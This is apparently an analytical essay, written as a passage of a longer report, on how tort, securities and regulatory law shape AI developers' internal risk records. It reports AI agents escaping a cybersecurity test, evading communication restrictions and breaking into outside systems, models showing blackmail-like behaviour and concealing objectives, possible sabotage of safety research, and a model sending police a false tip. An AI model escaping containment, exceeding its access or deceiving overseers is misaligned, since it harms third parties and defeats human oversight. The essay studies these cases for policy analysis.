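In the first experiment, the company chose not to change a car's electrical system, though the change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had corrected the problem in later designs. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

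One group read that the company had done no analysis. The company "thought there might be some risk" but did not believe the risk was significant, and the car had one of the best safety records in its class. A second group read that the company had weighed the cost of the change against the lives it would save, valuing each life at $800,000, the amount of the compensation. A third group read that the company had used $3 million a life, the federal road safety agency's figure at the time. The change would have cost $40 million and saved ten lives, worth $8 million at the lower value and $30 million at the higher, so the cost exceeded the benefit in both cases.

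The second experiment tested two ways to make the analysis look better. In one version, a staff engineer did the analysis but the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls, and that in this case it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
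|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis with its purpose explained | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method fared worst. Viscusi suspects that the value of life acted as an anchor, a number that biases later estimates towards it. If a company values a life at $3 million, a juror who wants it to care more about safety will pick a larger number. The results fit this explanation reasonably well, since the median award was about four times the company's figure in one version and about three times in the other.

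The analysis made awards larger, but it isn't clear that it made them more common. The working paper *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) states in its abstract that systematic analyses "boost the frequency" of punitive awards. But in the 2015 article, Viscusi reports that the analysis valuing a life at $800,000 did not change how many people favoured punitive damages. There was little room for an increase, because 85% favoured them even when the company had done no analysis.

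The version with an explanation is the most encouraging for companies, but the evidence for it is weak. Support for punitive damages was nine percentage points lower than in the group with no analysis. If each group contained about 100 people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The two groups also took part in different experiments. The median award was no lower than in the group with no analysis, so the explanation seems at best to have offset the extra punishment for having done an analysis. In a further test, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions, so better instructions from the judge may not help much either.

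MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results for the sake of argument but questions Viscusi's explanation that hindsight bias caused them. Everyone in the experiment knew that the accident had happened, and only the company's reasoning differed between the groups. The results don't show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that a disagreement over values may explain some of the effect. Many people think it is wrong to trade lives for money, and may want to punish a company for doing so even if they understand the odds perfectly.

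If the explanation is that jurors misjudge probabilities, a company could try to correct their estimates with evidence about how the risk looked beforehand. If jurors object to the trade-off itself, that evidence will not change their minds. A law that hides the analysis, as Viscusi proposes, would then override a moral judgment that juries are arguably there to make.

MacCoun also warns that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a real trial. The participants read a short story, whereas the Pinto jury sat through six months of evidence and argument. They also answered alone, without deliberating. Groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, which might help companies, but in other mock-jury experiments deliberation made punitive awards larger and more erratic. The $10 million median is best read as a sign that a sound analysis can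 backfire. A judge today would probably reduce an award that large, because it is 12.5 times the compensation in the story.

### From a priced defect to a speculative entry

The car makers' documents described defects that engineers understood. The plaintiffs could show the jury which part failed, what a better one cost and who had decided not to buy it. The invented register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research would give plaintiffs much less evidence. It describes an unproven mechanism, doesn't state the cost of the precaution and records no decision to save money.

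The Pinto opinion strengthens the developer's argument that punitive damages require awareness of a probable danger. The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer malice if Ford acted in conscious disregard of the "possible results". Ford objected that almost every design decision disregards some possible danger. The appeals court agreed that the rule should refer to the probability of injury, not the possibility. It still ruled against Ford on this point because it thought that jurors who heard the instructions as a whole could not have applied them to innocent conduct. The plaintiffs had also argued that injuries were virtually certain and that management knew this from the crash tests. A plaintiff would find it hard to argue the same from an entry that says "likelihood not estimable". The court also refused to make Grimshaw prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a standard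 that California has since adopted.

The experiments are harder to apply. The company in the "no analysis" group vaguely suspected a danger but thought it insignificant, which is closer to a speculative risk than the careful calculations in the other groups. Participants still favoured punishing that company 85% of the time. This suggests that jurors may punish a developer that merely suspected a danger, but the experiment didn't test whether writing the suspicion down makes things worse.

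If anchoring explains the larger awards, an entry without figures should be safer in court than one with them. That would give companies an unfortunate incentive to leave out figures, which make a risk record useful for setting priorities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes a hypothetical register entry in which a company aims to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Jurors who read such an entry would see both a large sum and a level of risk that the company had decided to accept.

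A speculative entry might also do more damage than a car maker's memo. The *Moseley* jurors were angry that GM knew of the danger, and a juror could likewise conclude that an AI company knew if it had recorded a risk as "catastrophic" and left the entry open. A car maker can at least argue that people accept some danger in exchange for affordable cars, whereas an AI developer would have to explain why it continued without knowing how likely a catastrophe was. A variation on Viscusi's experiment could test this cheaply. Mock jurors would all read about the same AI accident, but in different versions the company would have recorded nothing, recorded a speculative entry and left it open, or recorded the entry and run the experiments it listed.

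Until someone runs that test, the clearest warning from the car cases is about what a company writes after it records a risk. The proposal that hurt Ford in both *Grimshaw* and *Stubblefield* set out how much the company would save by waiting two years to protect fuel tanks. A plaintiff's lawyer would have very similar evidence if the developer's managers received a memo saying that rerunning the safety experiments would cost $2 million, and replied that the work could wait until next year.

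## Does securities law push speculative risks into the record or out of it?

A company that sells shares to the public has to write about danger, even if defence lawyers advise its staff to write less about it. Its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must include risk factors, which tell investors what could make the investment lose value. The company first lists them in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), which is part of Form S-1, and then updates them each year in its annual report, Form 10-K.

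SEC rules call for a company to disclose "material" risks and explain how each one could affect it or its shares. Harm to anyone else therefore belongs in the filing only if it could also hurt the company or its shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus presents catastrophic harm, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic.

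### When a speculative risk is material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts follow the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), which held that materiality depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be, in light of everything else the company does. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before it announced the merger sued because they thought the denials had kept the share price down.

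Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly the valuation SpaceX sought before it went public in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected loss | Expected loss on a $100 share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1.75 million | 0.01 cents |
| 0.1% | $1.75 billion | 10 cents |
| 10% | $175 billion | $10 |

Any investor would want to know about a 10% chance. The 0.1% chance is harder to classify. Few companies would call $1.75 billion trivial, but it is equivalent to 10 cents on a $100 share, which can easily move that much in a few minutes. The Court set no threshold. The invented register entry about a model that undermines safety research could belong in any of these rows, because it lists the likelihood as "not estimable".

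NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarises the materiality test as multiplying probability by magnitude. The Court wrote of "balancing" the two, so a judge can apply the test without exact figures. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give a danger that has the highest possible severity but almost no evidence behind it. A cautious lawyer will usually include such a danger in the filing, since companies rarely get sued for warning investors too much.

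Securities law also measures magnitude differently from a safety law. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so human extinction would cost them no more money than an ordinary bankruptcy. California's SB 53 counts some incidents that do more than $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, but $1 billion is about 0.06% of this company's value. Such an incident might be immaterial unless it also drove away customers or led a government to take the model off the market.

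Some people at Anthropic have estimated the probability anyway. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an employee put it above 10%. These are personal guesses about AI in general, and investors can already read them, so a company could hardly mislead anyone by leaving them out of a filing. A guess of 10% in a private register is more dangerous to the company because, as with the car makers' memos, it gives a plaintiff a number to use in the test, and so the company has a reason to leave the likelihood field blank.

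### Silence, half-truths and risks that have already happened

Securities law often lets a company stay silent about a risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders complained that a company had not told them how a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel threatened its storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Shareholders have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. An AI developer that never mentions its safety research is therefore safer from such a claim than one that praises the research and omits serious doubts about it.

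Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares can sue if the prospectus left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The pressure to disclose is therefore strongest when a company goes public.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has begun to happen. In March 2018, Google staff found a bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let shareholders sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

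The same court went further in a 2023 ruling against Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook had warned that outsiders *could* misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but the court allowed the claim to continue. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dropped the case in November 2024 without ruling.

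Both decisions came before trial, so they show what shareholders may allege, not what a jury would find. But the Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, so their lawyers have to take the principle seriously. The principle is hard to apply to a speculative risk. If a developer found that a model's buggy code had distorted one safety experiment, the company would have to decide whether sabotage was still hypothetical without knowing whether the bug was an innocent mistake.

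The *Alphabet* memo also illustrates the defence lawyers' point about documents. Shareholders have to show that the company made a misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and the memo helped them show it. But Alphabet could have avoided the problem by disclosing the bug, and without the memo its managers would have known less about what they were deciding.

Public companies can't simply keep their executives ignorant, because SEC rules require them to have "disclosure controls", procedures for ensuring that information they must disclose is recorded and reaches the people who write the filings. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurer, about $488,000 under this rule. Its security staff had known for months about a fault that exposed customers' documents, but nobody had told the executives who made the company's public statement. The rule is the closest that securities law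 comes to requiring an internal risk record, but it covers only information that the company has to disclose. Whether it covers a speculative risk therefore depends on whether the risk is material.

### When the public account and the internal record disagree

Once a company has described a risk in public, shareholders can compare that description with the company's other records. Pao and colleagues give the example of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but state and federal rules required it to report what had happened. Shareholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed after comparing the two accounts.

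The court also held that investors could sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. "Catastrophic risk" could create a similar problem for AI developers now that state laws define the term. An investor might ask why a company uses it freely in a prospectus but does not apply it to any risk in its confidential summaries to regulators.

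Pao and colleagues advise companies to send all public statements about AI through one review process, use plain words in public, and document the factual basis for each claim before making it. Following this advice would improve the internal evidence but make the public wording less precise. It might also lead reviewers to tone down an alarming internal entry to match the public version. Connecticut's rule that employees' risk reports must reach the directors would make it harder to tone down entries this way.

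Cornerstone Research, cited by Pao and colleagues, counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 129% more than in 2023. That is still a small number, and it includes every kind of claim about AI.

The Cruise comparison worked because both accounts described an event that had happened. A developer's statement that sabotage is unlikely is an opinion, and the Supreme Court treats opinions differently. In *Omnicare* (2015), it held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits facts that undercut its basis. In the Court's example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can call the practice legal without mentioning the doubt.

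By analogy, a developer could record one engineer's worry about sabotage and still tell investors that it considers the risk low, if more experienced colleagues had looked into the worry and disagreed. Its legal position would be much weaker if the worry came from the head of safety research and nobody had run experiments to test it.

### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995. It protects a public company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that a large part of the benefit is avoiding discovery, because the cost of producing documents often makes companies settle.

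In most federal securities cases, discovery cannot begin until the judge has decided whether the complaint is strong enough. Shareholders therefore have to write their complaint without the company's risk record, unless somebody leaks it. The *Alphabet* shareholders knew about the memo because a newspaper had reported on it. A negligence complaint usually has to meet a lower standard, so an engineer who worries about lawsuits has more to fear from injured people than from investors.

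The safe harbour doesn't cover any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", according to the statute on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. PolicyRisk lists the same exclusion in a parallel provision, in a version dated April 2026. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies going public do not share their financial projections with investors. This is some evidence that fear of liability keeps speculative statements out of public documents.

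But companies must disclose risk factors, while their projections are usually voluntary and optimistic. Under the courts' own "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can protect a company that made an optimistic forecast, even in an IPO. A company that promises investors rapid growth from AI therefore has a good reason to warn them about catastrophe in the same document. Neither protection helps a company that misstates a past event.

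### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

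ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the filing's most widely quoted sentence in full. In it, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns, and that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gives neither a probability nor its own opinion there. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to look like a normal business.

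That criticism of the sentence is fair, but Anthropic is more direct elsewhere. Nolan quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour by those models "could undermine that work". It adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

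This is almost exactly the hazard and cause in the invented register entry. A real developer has described the risk in a public document that carries section 11 liability. Fear of lawsuits evidently did not keep the general idea out of the public record, and securities law probably helped put it there.

Anthropic also mentions harms that have already occurred. It discloses that four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. It writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A lawyer who had read the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* rulings would choose this kind of wording, because nobody can later complain that Anthropic presented the problem as purely hypothetical.

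Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a warning to investors about their own possible losses, but it should worry potential victims more, because a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one.

According to Chakravorti, Anthropic lists its public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

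SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 with a much shorter list of risk factors than Anthropic's. SpaceX's list fills about 38 of 277 pages, compared with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's September draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). MLex (2026) describes SpaceX's warnings about AI regulation and about the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot Grok, which could produce explicit or non-consensual images. The Jerusalem Post reports a further warning that xAI could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images.

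These warnings concern harms that regulators were already investigating, so SpaceX did not have to speculate about whether they could happen. The page counts are a poor measure of honesty, because SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, and a long list can hide an important risk. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a complaint about a more ordinary matter, the departure of xAI's co-founders. Four days after the shares began trading, a shareholder group told the SEC that the filing had not mentioned it.

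### What companies write in their annual reports

A study of annual reports shows how unusual Anthropic's prospectus is. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

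The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business descriptions. Many of these companies probably saw AI as an outside threat, but the pattern also fits lawyers adding a fashionable warning because it has no downside.

The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk in the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They chose the 10 largest American technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but not as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence and settled disagreements by discussion. The filings contained an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on risks to society, such as cyberattacks and bias. None of the 50 companies disclosed anything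 about dangerous AI capabilities or risks from several AI systems interacting.

The absence of warnings to investors about dangerous capabilities is more significant for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon than for others in the sample, such as American Airlines or a helium producer, because those four build advanced models or invest heavily in companies that do. The technology companies often blamed risks on third parties who might misuse their products, and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating those risks.

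The search would miss sentences that refer only to "our models", as parts of Anthropic's passage on safety research do. The filings also predate the incidents of 2026, so companies may disclose more in later reports. Still, these companies faced the same materiality test as Anthropic, and the researchers found nothing about the subject in their filings. Securities law leaves so much room for judgment that a company's lawyers can justify either disclosing these risks or omitting them.

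Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier research on climate and cybersecurity, which found that companies often under-reported risks until regulators intervened. SEC guidance on cybersecurity made companies' disclosures longer, but researchers disagree about whether it improved them.

### Whether a public warning can replace the internal entry

A broad public warning could make an internal entry safer to write. If the prospectus already shows that the company foresaw the danger, a plaintiff has less need of the entry to prove it. The nonprofits that sued several AI developers in November 2026 cited public warnings by the companies' leaders.

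The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Suppose the jury now adds $300 million in damages if it sees only the prospectus, and the original $500 million if it also sees the entry. The company then expects to pay $13 million without the entry and $14.6 million with it, so writing the entry leaves it $1.6 million worse off, compared with $3.25 million before. Even if the entry added nothing to the damages, the company would still be $0.7 million worse off.

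Anthropic's prospectus can show that the company foresaw sabotage of its safety research, but a risk factor doesn't normally name a responsible person, list an experiment or record that the experiment is unfinished. The protection is weakest for these details, which are the parts of a risk-record entry most useful to both colleagues and plaintiffs.

A public warning gives a company more protection against investor lawsuits. If the company warns in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine safety research, it can record the same risk internally without contradicting what it told investors. But if it then tests for the risk and gets a worrying result, its internal record can diverge from the public warning. The company might have to disclose in its next report that the problem has occurred, and its share price might fall. A public company therefore has a reason to record the risk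 and then delay the work the entry calls for.

A warning in a securities filing could also take the place of an entry in the company's risk record. Lawyers write risk factors for investors, and no engineer has to do anything once the filing is finished. A manager who wanted to avoid discussing sabotage in detail could point out that the company had already disclosed the risk.

Anthropic has both kinds of document. In its February risk report, published eight months before the prospectus, Anthropic describes how it monitors internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and checks proposed changes to its software. The prospectus didn't replace that report, but it can't have prompted it either. Anthropic also markets itself on safety, so its reporting is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. A better test would compare developers' internal registers from before and after the companies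 went public, to see whether the speculative entries became more detailed or disappeared.

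## Do regulators, campaigners and the public punish companies for their warnings?

A company may leave a speculative risk out of its record because it fears that regulators, campaigners or the public will punish it if the warning becomes public. In 2026, AI developers published speculative warnings, measurements of what their models could do, and reports of incidents, which allows a rough test of that fear. If candour itself attracts punishment, speculative warnings should have drawn a hostile response even when no measurement or incident accompanied them.

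### The June order against Anthropic

On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models entirely that night. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement withdrawing the order mentions deemed exports (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the order probably covered foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff.

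Anthropic had been open about what such models could do. In April it held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and the order came three days later.

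The government did not publish the order, so the reasons for it are partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's description, in which the order cites "national security authorities". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) links the order to concerns about the models' security capabilities. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30 after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that controlled technology ends up with people who shouldn't have it. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

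This evidence suggests that the government was reacting to a measured capability. Lawfare (October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so Anthropic's habit of issuing warnings can't fully explain the government's actions.

Politics may have played a part too. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic was also already in court with the administration. According to TPI Media Group, it had sued in March over its designation as a national security supply-chain risk, calling the designation retaliation for its refusal to let the government use Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute was about how a customer could use the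 model, not about a warning.

The June order gives a developer some reason to be nervous about recording hacking scores, since a government can act on them. It gives much less reason to leave out the hypothetical register entry about a model that undermines its developer's safety research, because blocking foreigners' access to the model would not reduce that danger.

### Subpoenas, European questions and a false police tip

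In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents found ways to communicate despite restrictions meant to prevent it, then exploited vulnerabilities to reach the internet (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). OpenAI acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face published its own findings. Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models.

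The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responded with an investigation. It sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

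The incidents prompted these demands, though the companies' warnings may have contributed indirectly. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the demands came amid growing public concern about frontier models, and executives who talk about extinction have presumably added to that concern.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A public warning generally helps a company in a deception case, because the agency has to show that the company misled people. Investigators can also compare what the company promised in its marketing with what its engineers wrote. A broad request for documents about safeguards might well reach the hypothetical risk-record entry, even though the entry didn't prompt the investigation. If the company had advertised its safety tests as reliable, the entry could help show that the advertising was misleading.

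Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how reassuring the public about safety can lead to legal trouble. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes a complaint filed in June that accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave minors dangerous content and encouraged dependency. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes the other allegations "upon information and belief", which is normal before discovery. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion is still pending and that OpenAI said after the filing it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

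Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They seek penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. The alleged injuries have already happened, but the order would address a speculative risk. A company that has never mentioned self-improving AI could face the same request over similar injuries.

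In Europe, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the break-ins, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Both companies had disclosed the break-ins themselves. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it has an exemption for research.

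The possible fines are much larger than those in the American state laws on frontier AI. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions, so withholding information becomes risky once an inquiry has begun.

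The clearest case of a company suffering for its openness is a much smaller incident. Anthropic reported on October 9 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police would probably never have learned that a model wrote the tip if Anthropic hadn't told them. But they objected to the delay, not to the disclosure, and Anthropic would have avoided much of the criticism if it had reviewed its logs sooner.

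### The lawsuit to freeze new models

On November 12, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely both on harmful incidents and on the companies' own acknowledgments that AI could someday destroy humanity.

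The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* shows how the plaintiffs use this material. Its first 11 paragraphs cite the following evidence of danger:

| Evidence | Number | Details | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5 | The July break-in; an attempted hack of a university's digital library; access to an Australian health database; the false police tip; access to Georgia vote counts behind a paywall | Already happened |
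| Executives' statements | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI (3), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2), Elon Musk of SpaceX (2), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (1) | Speculative warnings |
| Company documents | 2 | Anthropic's amended prospectus; a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence | Speculative warnings |

The plaintiffs also take their definition of an agent from an OpenAI guide, but that guide isn't evidence of danger. Every statement and company document in the table was public, and none came from an internal risk record.

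Many of the warnings are old. Four of the eight executives' statements date from 2014 to 2016, before Anthropic or xAI existed. Altman's best-known remark, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", dates from 2015. An earlier plaintiff, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, also relied on that remark, but grants in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. As defence lawyers tell their clients, a flippant comment can resurface in lawsuits more than ten years later. But executives can't withdraw these statements, so becoming more guarded now would remove little of this evidence.

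The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop "unlawful" or "unfair" business practices. To prove a practice unlawful, plaintiffs usually show that it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
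- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. An executive's warning helps show that a company knew of a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real or that a model will cause the harm soon enough for a judge to intervene.

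A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had sued the insurer Aetna. The organisation must have spent the resources responding to the practice, not preparing to sue. The AI companies can still argue that campaigning against dangerous technology is part of these groups' normal work.

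EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want court orders barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

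In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could use such warnings to stop AI before a disaster. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of incidents persuasive but the existential claims speculative, and thinks the plaintiffs will struggle to get the injunction. He also objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a model as a lack of control over it. Nobody can predict the behaviour of aircraft or medicines with complete certainty, but companies are allowed to sell them because people can test, limit and monitor the risks. This is a fair objection to a complete ban, but it doesn't settle whether the existing controls on AI are good enough.

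Even a small risk of an injunction could be expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a freeze would cost a developer $100 billion and that its public warnings raise the chance of a freeze by 1 in 10,000. The warnings would cost the company $10 million on average, about three times the cost of the invented register entry in the earlier model. Leaving the entry out would save none of that money, because the nonprofits could bring their case without it.

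The entry could later be used as evidence. The plaintiffs allege that the companies *know* they have no reliable way to control their models, and internal documents are the obvious place to look for proof. An entry about models writing a growing share of the safety research would also support the plaintiffs' request to stop AI from conducting research autonomously. California's state courts usually let discovery start early, without the automatic pause that protects companies in most federal securities cases.

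On the other hand, a judge decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury, and can't award punitive damages. The main danger in the car makers' cases was that a written analysis would outrage jurors. A judge may more easily see that "mechanism unproven" describes the limits of what the company knows.

Acting on a warning can also lead to a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case, which CBS News also reported, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company that takes its speculative risks seriously may therefore prefer to slow down alone, which is commercially much harder than slowing down with its rivals.

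### Investors, customers and the company's image

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite headlines about its prospectus saying that its AI could end humanity. Two days after the San Francisco lawsuit, EconoTimes reported that the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that it sold 980 million at $83. That raised about 26% more than the earlier plan would have raised at its top price, and the shares rose 17% on their first day.

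The warnings evidently didn't prevent a successful sale, but they may have lowered the price. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company without them. Later share prices don't help much. Fortune (December 2026) reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by December 4, and swings that large would hide the effect of any single warning.

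Investors also have an unusual reason to ignore warnings about extinction. Selling a company's shares protects them from the cost of its lawsuits but not from extinction. A more specific admission, such as that faulty code might have invalidated the company's safety tests, might worry them more, because they could sell its shares and buy a competitor's. Their calm about extinction is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to the invented entry.

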